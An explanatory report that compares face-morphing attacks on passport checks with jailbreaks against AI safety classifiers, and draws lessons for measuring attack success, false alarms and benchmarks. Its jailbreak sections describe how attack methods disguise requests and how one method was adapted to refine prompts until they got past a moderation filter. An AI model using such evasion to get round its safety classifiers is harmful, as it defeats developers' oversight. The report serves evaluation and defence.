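# What face-morphing attacks on biometric systems teach about attacks on AI safety classifiers

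## Face morphs, morph detectors and AI safety classifiers

A face morph is an image that blends photographs of two or more people's faces and resembles each of them. If a passport office accepts one as a passport photo, two people can travel on the same passport. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) first described the attack. Since then, biometrics researchers have measured how often morphs fool face-recognition software and human examiners. They have also built and tested morph detectors, classifiers that predict whether an image is a morph.

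Developers of advanced AI models now rely on a similar tool, the safety classifier. This is a model that flags harmful requests or responses, and it is separate from the AI model it guards and from that model's own training to refuse. Its hardest cases include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to give help its developer meant to block. Morph detectors and safety classifiers both have to find a few inputs that somebody has built to look legitimate among many that are. Morph researchers have worked on this problem for twelve years, with standard error rates and public benchmarks, so their results may help people who build AI safeguards.

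### How one passport comes to serve two people

The usual scenario, described by Ferrara and Franco (2022) in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, involves a wanted person and an accomplice with no criminal record. The accomplice applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces. The officer accepts the photo because it looks like the applicant, and the office issues a passport with the morph on its chip. The wanted person then takes this passport to an automated border gate, where a camera takes a live photograph and face-recognition software, called a matcher, compares it with the photo on the chip. The matcher scores how similar the two images are and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. Since the morph contains features of both faces, it can score above the threshold with either person, which opens the gate.

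The passport passes the optical and electronic integrity checks at the gate because those checks detect alterations, and nobody has altered it since the office issued it. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ngan and Grother (2025) call this a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document.

For the attack to work, the morph has to resemble the accomplice closely and show no suspicious flaws, or the officer will reject it. The matcher also has to accept it for both people. These requirements conflict, because a blend that leans towards the accomplice is more likely to get past the officer but less likely to match the wanted person at the gate. Ferrara and Franco nevertheless show a morph that is almost indistinguishable from the accomplice and still carries enough of the second face to fool commercial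 matchers. The choice of accomplice also matters. Ngan and Grother point out that a morph of two people of the same sex and of similar age and race is considerably harder to spot than a morph of a man and a woman, which an alert official would usually notice.

All this depends on the applicant supplying the photo. The alternative is trusted capture, in which the authority controls how the photo is taken so that the applicant cannot alter it. Many application processes still lack it, according to the international standard for morphing tests, ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025). Americans who renew online upload a digital photo, which a tool checks against basic requirements and an employee then reviews, according to Biometric Update's *US passport photo plan points to new layer of remote biometric verification*. The Australian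 Passport Office (2026) takes printed photos, which its systems and staff then review. Germany stopped accepting photos supplied by applicants on 1 May 2025. Photos there now come either from a camera at the authority or from a photographer over a secure channel, and the Federal Ministry of the Interior gives the risk of forged photos as the reason. Such a change does not remove morphs from passports already issued.

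In July 2026 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a further step for American applications, a live check of the applicant's face through a phone or computer camera. If the check only compares the applicant with the submitted photo, it would not stop a morph, because the morph already resembles the applicant.

### Where each check comes in

When someone applies in a country that accepts applicants' own photos, a human examiner decides whether the photo shows the applicant and meets the rules. If the office has a morph detector, the detector also scores the photo at this stage, and the examiner handles any photo it flags. The matcher has a smaller role at this stage. Some offices can use one to compare the new photo with those of past applicants. At a renewal, this sometimes reveals a morph, because the applicant's old photos are the best matches but score lower than they would against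 a genuine photo.

At the gate, the matcher compares the live photo with the chip photo and accepts or rejects the pair, usually with no officer looking. If the border authority has added a morph detector, it can examine the same pair. An officer takes over when either system raises an alarm.

Morph detectors come in two forms. Single-image detection (S-MAD) examines only the suspect photograph, looking for traces of blending such as doubled edges around the iris or uneven skin texture. It suits passport offices, which may have no other photograph of a first-time applicant.

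Differential detection (D-MAD) compares the suspect photograph with a trusted photograph of the person presenting it, such as one the gate has just taken. It often checks whether the two photographs show the same person, rather than looking for flaws in one image, which helps it stay accurate across different morphing programs.

An alarm from either kind of detector only starts an investigation. Ngan and Grother advise passport examiners to look for visible flaws, read the data stored in the image file, compare the photo with any earlier ones and, if doubt remains, require a new photo taken under trusted conditions. For border checks, they advise a second inspection with a fresh, high-quality photo, so that staff can run the detector and the matcher again. Staff must still interpret the results carefully, because ageing, injury or surgery can lower a similarity score much as a morph does.

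### Two errors and one threshold

A morph detector scores each image, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. At any threshold, the detector can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases it flags as attacks. The table uses invented counts for a detector tested on 1,000 morphs and 10,000 bona fide images, which are unmorphed photographs of one person.

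| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Morphs flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Morphs let through | 100 | 300 |
| Bona fide images flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Bona fide images let through | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| **Miss rate** | 10% | 30% |
| **False alarm rate** | 5% | 1% |

The two columns show the same detector run at different thresholds, called operating points. Organisations usually set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate, then accept the miss rate that comes with it.

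The 2025 ISO/IEC standard calls the miss rate the morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) and the false alarm rate the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER). *Face Re-morphing* (2026) reports its results in these terms. Earlier papers used APCER (for misses) and BPCER (for false alarms) from an older standard on presentation attacks, in which someone holds up a print or wears a mask in front of the camera. Some papers still use the old names, including *Printed and Scanned* (October 2026).

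Papers also report error rates at different thresholds. Many give the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. This is useful for ranking detectors, but a passport office that ran a detector with an equal error rate of 5% at that threshold would flag one honest applicant in twenty. *Face Re-morphing* also reports the false alarm rate when the miss rate is held at 1%. NIST, in announcing its guide, gave the share of morphs that detectors catch when the false alarm rate is held at 1%. A reader comparing two detectors first has to check that both sets of figures hold the same error fixed.

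The best threshold depends on how much trouble an alarm causes. In Ngan and Grother's example, a passport agency that thinks morphs are rare might set it high enough that its review team can handle each day's false alarms. At a border gate, a morph detector stops some honest travellers in addition to those the matcher already turns away. The authority could compensate by loosening the matcher a little, which would admit more impostors, or by skipping morph detection for passports from countries with trusted capture. With remote enrolment, a lower threshold and more false alarms may be acceptable if an applicant whose photo sets off an alarm can go to an office and have a new photo taken.

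### The classifiers around an AI model

Developers first guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests, but this training has not been robust enough on its own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason they and others at Google DeepMind work on monitors, which are systems that check an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or activations and raise alerts (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

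Safety classifiers are monitors of this kind. One can read each request before it reaches the model, read each response the model produces, or read both together while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved to the last arrangement after testers found exchanges in which the request or the response looked harmless when a classifier read it alone.

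When a classifier flags a request, the system may block the answer or have a less capable model answer instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the two models, describes the second approach for Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Safety classifiers also take different inputs. A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model, and its input is text. An activation probe is a small classifier, sometimes little more than a weighted sum. Its input is the AI model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word).

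Kramár and colleagues note that checking all traffic with a guard model about as capable as the model it protects could double the cost. A probe adds almost nothing, because the protected model has already computed the activations it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the difference in computation for Gemma 3, a family of Google models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

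Anthropic's production system runs a probe on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a guard model. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's and the guard model's scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. That count includes any attacks it caught, so if nearly all the traffic was legitimate, the false alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and OpenAI says in an account of the safeguards for its Astra model that it added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

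AI developers have to choose an operating point, just as passport agencies do. In a note on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway the "safety margin". A wider margin means more false alarms and fewer misses, and Anthropic made Fable 5's wider than those of earlier models. It went further in biology, where it blocked almost every query at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

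An 85% cut in false alarms could come from moving the threshold of an existing classifier, which also increases misses, as in the table above, or from a better classifier, which can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that separates benign from risky requests more finely. But the announcement doesn't give the miss rate before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the cut came from the better classifier. On misses, Anthropic says only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

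Human review supplements the automatic layers. OpenAI (2025) describes combining real-time classifiers with human review to combat child sexual abuse material. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days and logs any human access to it. It keeps the data partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier might miss if it checks one exchange at a time.

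### Setting the two side by side

A web search and two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no published work that applies results from morph detection to AI safety classifiers. The closest papers connect the fields differently. For example, *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) tests language models as detectors by showing them a face image and asking for a score. The comparison in the next table is therefore this report's own inference, and no experiment has tested it directly.

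| | Passport control | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects the input | Matcher | The model's own trained refusals |
| Looks for attacks | Morph detector | Safety classifier |
| Reviews doubtful cases | Human examiner | Human reviewer |
| What the attack must do | A morph must resemble two people and look natural | A jailbreak must look permissible to the classifier and still work as a harmful request to the model |

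The analogy is weakest between the matcher and the trained refusals, since a matcher only measures likeness, while developers train refusals specifically to stop misuse. It is strongest for the attacker, who has to pass two tests with one input. A morph that leans too far towards one face stops matching the other. Similarly, heavily disguising a request makes it harder for the model to do the work. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly in plain form, but 49% under one jailbreak method and 32.3% under another. They found the gap between the two methods worrying, since it suggests that attackers can probably develop disguises that weaken the model less.

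## Vulnerability tests: how attack success is measured

Researchers run a vulnerability test without a morph detector. They make a set of morphs, use a face matcher to compare each morph with fresh photographs of the people in it, and count how often the matcher accepts. The result shows how much a border gate depends on someone catching the morph earlier.

### From twelve morphs to thousands

Ferrara and colleagues ran the first such test for *The Magic Passport* in 2014. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) lists only twelve digital morphs in the test set, all made with a free image editor. Ferrara's team marked matching facial features by hand in each pair of photographs and retouched the flaws left by blending. *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, credits the team with the first thorough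 investigation of commercial matchers. According to the University of Twente's *Face morphing* project page, live images of both people scored high against the morphed photograph.

Twelve carefully made morphs can prove that an attack is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it would work. To measure that, researchers needed larger sets and an agreed way of counting successful attacks.

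Researchers also needed a fair threshold, since any matcher will accept morphs if its threshold is low enough. They set it using two common error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, advises that automated gates keep the false match rate at 0.1% and the false non-match rate below 5%. Many morphing studies set their thresholds by the 0.1% figure.

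### Counting a morph only if it works for everyone in it

The usual measure is the mated morph presentation match rate, or MMPMR, which Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017), in *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, proposed. It takes three steps:

1. Compare the morph with a photograph of each contributor and note the similarity scores.
2. Keep the lowest score.
3. Count the morph as a success if that lowest score is above the threshold.

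MMPMR is the number of successful morphs divided by the total number of morphs. A morph succeeds only if its lowest score passes the threshold, because both people must be able to use the passport. At a threshold of 0.5, a morph that scores 0.90 with the accomplice and 0.45 with the wanted person fails, even though its average is above the threshold.

The 2019 survey by Scherhag and colleagues describes a real case using a commercial matcher with a threshold of 0.5. The two people in the morph scored only 0.03 against each other, well below the threshold, but four photographs of them scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against the morph.

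The comparison photographs must be different from the ones used to make the morph. Otherwise the test leaves out how much a face varies from one photograph to the next, and the morph looks more dangerous than it is.

When researchers have several photographs of each person, they have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a matcher accepts the morph against three of the accomplice's five photographs and two of the wanted person's five. One version of MMPMR counts this as a full success, because the morph matched each person at least once. Another multiplies the two shares, 0.6 × 0.4, and counts it as 0.24 of a success. A third measure, the fully mated morph presentation match rate, requires every photograph to match, so it counts this as a failure. All three are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the final percentage alone which one the researchers used.

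The morphs make an even larger difference. Ferrara and Franco tested three commercial matchers, all top performers in NIST's accuracy tests, at the thresholds their vendors gave for a 0.1% false match rate.

| Set of digital morphs | Number of morphs | Range of MMPMR across the three matchers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOLAB-1.0 | 80 | 90.0–98.8% | 95.0% |
| AMSL | 2,175 | 84.8–99.1% | 92.7% |
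| MorphDB | 100 | 50.0–78.0% | 62.7% |
| SOTAMD | 2,045 | 46.4–69.1% | 55.4% |

The same software at the same thresholds accepted 95% of one set of morphs and 55% of another. Ferrara and Franco attribute this to several differences between the sets. The two sets with the highest rates contain only equal blends, while the others include morphs that lean towards one person. In SOTAMD, the comparison photographs also come from simulated border gates, with uneven lighting and some greyscale images. Within SOTAMD, the matchers accepted 80% of equal blends on average but only 32% of blends with 30% of one face and 70% of the other. An MMPMR therefore describes a combination of matcher, threshold, morphs and comparison photographs, not the matcher alone.

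### Correcting for a matcher that rejects everybody

A gate that turned every traveller away would have an MMPMR of zero. To stop a bad matcher from looking secure, Scherhag and colleagues also proposed the relative morph match rate:

RMMR = 1 + MMPMR − (1 − false non-match rate)

The ones cancel, so RMMR is the MMPMR plus the false non-match rate. In one of their illustrations, a matcher accepts 41% of morphs and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine comparisons, for an RMMR of 42%. In another, the threshold is so strict that the matcher accepts no morphs but rejects 55% of genuine comparisons, for a worse RMMR of 55%.

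A gate that rejects everybody has an RMMR of 100%, and so does a gate that accepts every morph and every honest traveller. An authority would deal with these two failures in opposite ways, so the two rates behind RMMR are more informative than their sum. RMMR is still useful as a warning against reading MMPMR alone.

### A table instead of a single rate

Neither measure shows whether a morph works reliably or only succeeded once by chance, or whether it would also fool a different vendor's gate. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single rate with a table. The cell in row *r* and column *c* gives the share of morphs that succeed on at least *r* attempts for each contributor, with at least *c* matchers.

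An invented example has four morphs, two matchers and three attempts per person. Each cell below gives the number of successful attempts by the accomplice, then by the wanted person.

| | Matcher X | Matcher Y |
|---|---|---|
| Morph 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| Morph 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Morph 3 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Morph 4 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

Take "at least two attempts, at least one matcher". Morphs 1 and 2 qualify, because both people got through matcher X at least twice. Morph 3 fails because the wanted person got through only once on each matcher, and morph 4 never worked for the wanted person at all. Two of four is 50%. Doing the same for every combination gives the Morphing Attack Potential:

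| | At least 1 matcher | Both matchers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 attempt | 75% | 50% |
| At least 2 attempts | 50% | 25% |
| All 3 attempts | 25% | 0% |

The formula counts matchers separately for each contributor, so a morph that worked for the accomplice only on matcher X and for the wanted person only on matcher Y would still count as fooling one matcher. No morph in the example depends on this, but some in a real table could.

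Ferrara and colleagues computed the table for all 5,748 SOTAMD morphs, digital and printed, using ten gate photographs of each person and four openly available matchers. Of these morphs, 39.6% succeeded at least once with at least one matcher, but only 1.3% did so with all four. The share that succeeded on all ten photographs with at least one matcher was 7.6%.

The paper explains that these matchers accepted fewer morphs than commercial software because they were too strict with everyone, so the lower numbers are not reassuring. At the chosen thresholds, three of the four rejected between 27% and 32% of genuine comparisons, far above the 5% that Frontex allows. The three commercial matchers accepted more than half of the same morphs on average. Ferrara and colleagues had avoided commercial products to keep from exposing weaknesses in gates already in service, and they advise future testers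 to choose matchers that work differently from one another but are equally accurate.

The table's extra detail is useful when two morphing methods have different strengths, because a single percentage would only show one as better overall. In the same study, one method did better when its morphs had to fool one or two matchers on up to seven attempts. Another did slightly better when the morphs had to fool three or four matchers, or to succeed on eight or more attempts.

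ISO/IEC adopted this measure in its 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 20059. The standard defines the kinds of image manipulation it covers, including those that let several people share one identity, and explains how to calculate and display the table. It covers morphs with more than two contributors and applies to iris and finger images as well as faces. Testers choose the number of attempts and the systems to match the case they want to simulate, such as gates from several vendors.

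ISO/IEC has standardised a way to compare morphing methods. According to the standard's introduction, such an evaluation "is not a security evaluation", and the table leaves out much of what determines whether an attack works, including the passport officer's check.

### Why a matcher accepts two people in one image

Modern matchers turn each photograph into a list of numbers, a vector, and compare the vectors. Many scale every vector to length one and use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose two people's vectors, **u** and **v**, have a similarity of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.4. The matcher correctly treats them as different people. Now take the average of the two vectors and scale it back to length one:

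- The squared length of **u** + **v** is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4, so its length is about 1.55.
- The scaled average is **m** = (**u** + **v**) / 1.55.
- Its similarity to **u** is (1 + 0.2) / 1.55, or about 0.77, and its similarity to **v** is the same.

Both are far above 0.4. If two faces have similarity *s*, the point halfway between them has a similarity of √((1 + *s*) / 2) to each. For two unrelated faces, with *s* = 0, that is still 0.71. The halfway point would fall below 0.4 only if *s* were below −0.68, with the two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions.

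Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reject this average. But the threshold has to be low enough to accept the same person after some years or under different lighting, and a threshold that low also accepts a morph.

Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, call the halfway point the worst case because no other vector is as similar to both people. They also measured how far real images fall short of it, using 506 pairs of similar-looking people and thresholds that kept false matches below 0.1%. The halfway vectors would have fooled all three of their matchers every time. Ordinary morphs, made by aligning and blending photographs, had MMPMRs of 97.3%, 85.4% and 63.0% on the three matchers.

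Part of the gap arises because a matcher converts pixels to a vector through a complicated function, so the vector for a blended photograph may not be halfway between the vectors for the two originals.

Matchers also differ in how they arrange faces. Kelly and colleagues trained a network to produce images close to one matcher's halfway points. These images fooled that matcher every time but did worse than ordinary blends on the other two, with success rates of 33.6% and 47.9%. An attacker who doesn't know which matcher a gate uses can't simply aim for that matcher's worst case.

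The calculation also assumes that the gate compares the morph with the same photograph used to make it. Suppose a new photograph of the first person has a similarity of 0.7 to the old one and differs from it in ways unrelated to either face. Its similarity to **m** would be 0.7 × 0.77, or about 0.54. The morph would still pass, but by a much smaller margin. The vectors also don't show whether the morph looks like a natural photograph, which it must for a passport office to print it.

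### More accurate matchers, much the same vulnerability

NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation, which also tests morph detectors, can be used to check whether better matchers solve the problem. It plots each matcher's MMPMR against its false non-match rate on ordinary photographs, with every threshold set to give a false match rate of one in 10,000. A good matcher would be low on both.

Few were in 2022, when *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) presented some examples. The last column below adds the two rates to give the RMMR.

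| Matcher | Morphs accepted (MMPMR) | Genuine comparisons rejected | RMMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, very accurate | 24% | under 1% | under 25% |
| Ordinary, less accurate | 11% | 2.4% | 13.4% |
| Ordinary | 39% | 1.2% | 40.2% |
| Built to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% | 16.0% |

The matcher built to resist morphs accepted the fewest of them, but it also rejected one in nine genuine comparisons. One of the ordinary matchers had a better RMMR.

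In May 2026 NIST's Mei Ngan showed results for five leading developers at a European workshop. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, the developers' miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs was falling little if at all. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, illustrates the gain in accuracy with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two matchers from 2014 failed to match them, while matchers from 2024 and 2025 matched them with great confidence.

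At the same workshop, Annalisa Franco, who co-wrote *The Magic Passport*, presented early Morphing Attack Potential results that give some evidence against this. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reported that they suggest face recognition is getting better at coping with morphs, though the morphs are improving too. NIST's comparison deserves more weight for now because it covers more developers' products over a longer period.

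The vector picture suggests why a matcher can become more accurate without becoming more resistant to morphs. Developers improve a matcher by moving photographs of the same person closer together and photographs of different people further apart. Even if they did this so well that every pair of strangers had a similarity of 0, the point halfway between two strangers would still have a similarity of 0.71 to each. The threshold doesn't help, because testers set it using pairs of ordinary strangers, who score far lower than a morph does. The 2019 survey by Scherhag and colleagues adds that matchers which tolerate differences in lighting, pose, image quality and camera are also more vulnerable to attacks such as morphs because of that tolerance.

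This explanation fits the data, but nobody has shown that it is the whole cause. If it is right, developers would have to train matchers on harder cases than pairs of ordinary strangers. Ngan suggested identical twins, and said that if developers concentrate on telling them apart, "the morphing problem may naturally go away".

### When a jailbreak counts as a success

Tests of jailbreaks have had a counting problem much like the one that MMPMR solved. Many studies attacked an AI model with no safety classifier around it and counted every harmful answer as a success. Studies of classifiers can make the opposite mistake and count every prompt that the classifier fails to flag. But an attacker needs a prompt that gets past the classifier and also draws a harmful answer from the model, which may instead refuse, misunderstand or give a harmless answer.

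In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if a classifier flags neither the prompt nor the response and a separate judge model, GPT-4, rates the response harmful. They collected 417 harmful prompts in ten categories from existing benchmarks and paired each with a benign prompt on the same topic, such as a request for the history of bomb technology. They then ran ten published attack methods against seven AI models and six safety classifiers.

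Their results for one target, the small open model Mistral-7B, show how much the definition matters. The classifier is OpenAI's moderation service, applied only to the prompt.

| Attack method | Harmful response, no classifier | Harmful response and prompt not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Attacks | 99% | 0% |
| TAP | 97% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 53% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 38% |

The ranking nearly reverses. Adaptive Attacks and TAP search for wording that makes the model comply, and do little to make the prompt look harmless. ReNeLLM and DrAttack disguise the request, which gets more of their prompts past the classifier but yields fewer harmful answers. With DrAttack, another 30% of prompts went unflagged but produced nothing harmful. Xin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between evading detection and effectiveness, and it resembles the morph-maker's choice of how closely the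 morph should resemble the accomplice. But the comparison is between different methods, so it can't show how much effectiveness any one method would lose by adding more disguise.

The results also depended on the classifier. When Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, checked the prompts instead, none of the four methods got a harmful answer from an unflagged prompt more than 15% of the time.

Some of the study's figures don't follow its own strict definition. Its main tables give a "pass rate", the share of attacks flagged at neither stage, which includes attacks that failed. One method had a pass rate of 27% with OpenAI's moderation service, even though it never got a harmful answer from the model Qwen2.5-7B and so had a success rate of zero.

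The benign prompts are important for judging the paper's main finding, that at least one classifier can detect nearly every attack method. Prompt Guard, one of the six classifiers, flagged nearly every attack but also every benign prompt, so its high detection rate does not show that it can tell them apart. Llama Guard was much more useful, missing 4% of plain harmful prompts and flagging 6% of benign ones. Prompt Guard's fault is the kind RMMR was designed to expose, and it is a good reason to report false alarms next to every attack success rate.

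A smaller experiment in the same paper further weakens the headline result. Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept refining a prompt until the response also got past OpenAI's moderation service. With the classifier in place, this change raised the success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no classifier. The average number of refinement rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that classifiers increase the effort an attack requires, and they do, but here the increase averaged only 1.4 rounds.

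Most of the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024 and several are small, so the percentages don't describe the layered systems that now protect the most advanced models. The definition of success applies to those systems too, but it could be stricter. A yes-or-no judgement of harm doesn't measure how useful the answer was, and disguising a request can make a model's answers worse.

### Could the same table describe jailbreaks?

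Morphing Attack Potential measures both how reliably an attack works over repeated attempts and how many systems it works on. Both matter for jailbreaks too. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a jailbreak that works once may fail on the next attempt. A jailbreak that works on several companies' systems is more worrying than one that exploits a quirk of a single product. A table could give the share of jailbreaks that succeed on at least *r* of, say, ten attempts with at least *c* systems.

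The table would need some changes to work for AI safety classifiers. The two people in a morph go through the gate at different times, so testers can count their attempts separately. An attack on a classifier has to get past it and obtain a harmful answer in the same attempt, so testers have to record both results together and can't just multiply their averages. Published averages for each model, like those of Xin and colleagues, are also not enough to fill in the table, because they don't show whether the same prompts succeeded against every model. A universal jailbreak would add another dimension, the number of different harmful requests it works for.

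A traveller who fails at a gate a few times will meet an officer, but someone using an AI model may be able to try hundreds of times unless the developer notices and closes the account. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester who stopped at ten attempts would usually see none. For an attacker who needs only one answer, the top row of the table matters most, and the number of attempts it is based on should match what the developer's account controls allow.

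The warning about weak matchers also applies to jailbreak tests. If some systems in the test are poor at the harmful task, or refuse a large share of ordinary requests, jailbreaks will look less dangerous than they are. The systems should be similarly capable and have similar false alarm rates.

NIST's finding suggests that AI models, too, might become much more capable without becoming harder to jailbreak, but this is only a hypothesis. Matchers are built to measure likeness, and most of their developers never aimed for resistance to morphs, whereas AI developers train their models to refuse. The results of Xin and colleagues suggest that such training can make a large difference between models of similar size. With no classifier, TAP succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B but 31% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. A proper test would copy NIST's plot, charting jailbreak success against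 capability for many models from several years, with the rate of wrongly refused requests held fixed.

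## Independent benchmarks on sealed test data

Developers who test their own morph detector usually choose the test morphs too, and may make them with the same programs that produced the training examples. Good results are then weak evidence of how the detector would do on someone else's morphs. An independent benchmark avoids this problem by running many developers' software on the same images, which the evaluator holds. Ngan and Grother name two such benchmarks for morph detection, NIST's FATE MORPH and the University of Bologna's BOEP platform.

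### How FATE MORPH works

NIST opened the test in June 2018 and still accepts submissions. Developers anywhere can take part for free. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs offline on its own computers. For each image, the program returns a yes-or-no answer and a score from 0 to 1 indicating confidence that the image is a morph.

The images are sealed, or "sequestered" as NIST calls it, so developers have never seen them and a detector can't score well by having memorised them. But a developer can still download a public morphing program and make thousands of training morphs that closely resemble the sealed ones. NIST therefore also includes morphs made with methods it keeps secret, to test whether a detector can handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

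NIST sorts the morphs into three quality tiers. The sizes below come from the July 2020 edition of *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, by Ngan, Grother and colleagues.

| Tier | Source of the morphs | Size in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low quality | A public website, with little effort and plainly visible flaws | 1,183 morphs |
| 2, automated | Programs based on academic research | Nine main sets of 171 to 12,752 morphs |
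| 3, high quality | Mostly manual work with commercial tools, with few visible flaws | Sets of 323 and 108, plus 61 printed and scanned morphs |

NIST ran each detector on about a million unmorphed police mugshots and found the threshold at which the detector flagged 1% of them. For each morphing method, it then reported the share of morphs the detector missed at that threshold. NIST has since lowered the false alarm rate it uses for its leaderboard to 0.3%.

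Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of genuine photographs. A 0.3% rate means about 3,100 false alarms in a set of 1,047,389 mugshots, but only about one in a set of 300 photographs.

### The Bologna platform

The Bologna Online Evaluation Platform (BOEP) also runs software that developers upload. Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging* covers both BOEP and iMARS, a European research project on manipulated ID photographs that supplied several of BOEP's image sets.

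The largest set on BioLab's benchmark page, *Single-image Morph Attack Detection*, has 25,200 morphs from 16 morphing programs. A "hard" version keeps only the 6,522 that three commercial matchers accepted when comparing them with ten photographs of each contributor. This usefully links the benchmark to the vulnerability tests, because detecting morphs that the matcher at the gate would reject anyway adds little.

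BOEP fixes the miss rate at 10%, 5% or 1% and reports the resulting false alarm rate. Its largest single-image set has only 300 bona fide images, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false alarm rate of about 1%. BOEP is therefore better for comparing detectors across many morphing programs than for predicting how many honest applicants a passport office would flag.

Sealed data can also leak slowly through the scores. A developer who submits a hundred slightly different versions and keeps the best one has partly fitted the detector to images that nobody on the team has seen. Except on a small practice set, BioLab's *Differential Morph Attack Detection* makes developers wait 15 or 30 days between submissions to the same benchmark, which allows at most about 24 attempts a year.

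### Why one average is not enough

Suppose a tester makes 900 morphs with program A and 100 with program B, and runs two detectors at the same false alarm rate.

| | Missed from program A | Missed from program B | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 10% |
| Detector 2 | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 10% |

The averages are equal, but anyone who uses program B will get past detector 1 every time. If the tester had made 500 morphs with each program, the same detector would have averaged 50%. The average depends on the mix of attacks in the test, and an attacker can choose a different mix.

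*Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) compares prompts that ask an AI model to judge pairs of photographs. With one prompt, the model missed 23 of 120 morphs (19.17%). All 23 were among the 40 morphs made by the landmark method, which aligns and blends facial features. The model caught all 80 morphs made by the two other methods.

Breaking results down by attack type also leaves fewer examples in each group. The paper warns against reading zero misses in 40 morphs as perfect detection. A detector that misses 7% of such morphs would still catch all 40 about one time in twenty, so a benchmark that reports by attack type needs enough examples of each type.

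### What NIST found in 2020

By July 2020, three universities had submitted nine single-image detectors. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detectors generally missed more than 88% of the morphs, whatever the method. Ngan and colleagues described the technology as still in its infancy.

The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna. The table gives its miss rates on five of the sets.

| Set of morphs | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 10% false alarms |
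|---|---|---|
| Bologna's own morphing technique | 5% | 0% |
| "Combined", automated | 91% | 22% |
| "Splicing", automated | 91% | 30% |
| Public website | 100% | 99% |
| Manual, commercial tools | 100% | 97% |

NIST had made the first set from its own sealed photographs, with software based on the Bologna team's published technique. The detector could not have memorised the images, but it had a great advantage with the method. Pooling all twelve digital sets would have given a miss rate of about 87% and hidden the fact that the detector did well on one method and badly on the rest.

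Even the 5% may make the detector look better than it is. At the threshold its developers had chosen, it caught every morph in the Bologna set, but it also flagged 64% of the unmorphed photographs used to make those morphs, compared with only 9% of the mugshots. It may therefore have been responding partly to some other feature of the Bologna photographs, not just to blending. A large shared set of genuine images makes it possible to measure low false alarm rates, but it can hide this kind of shortcut if those images differ from the attacks in other ways. The problem is visible here because NIST's tables compare the morphs with both their source photographs and the mugshots.

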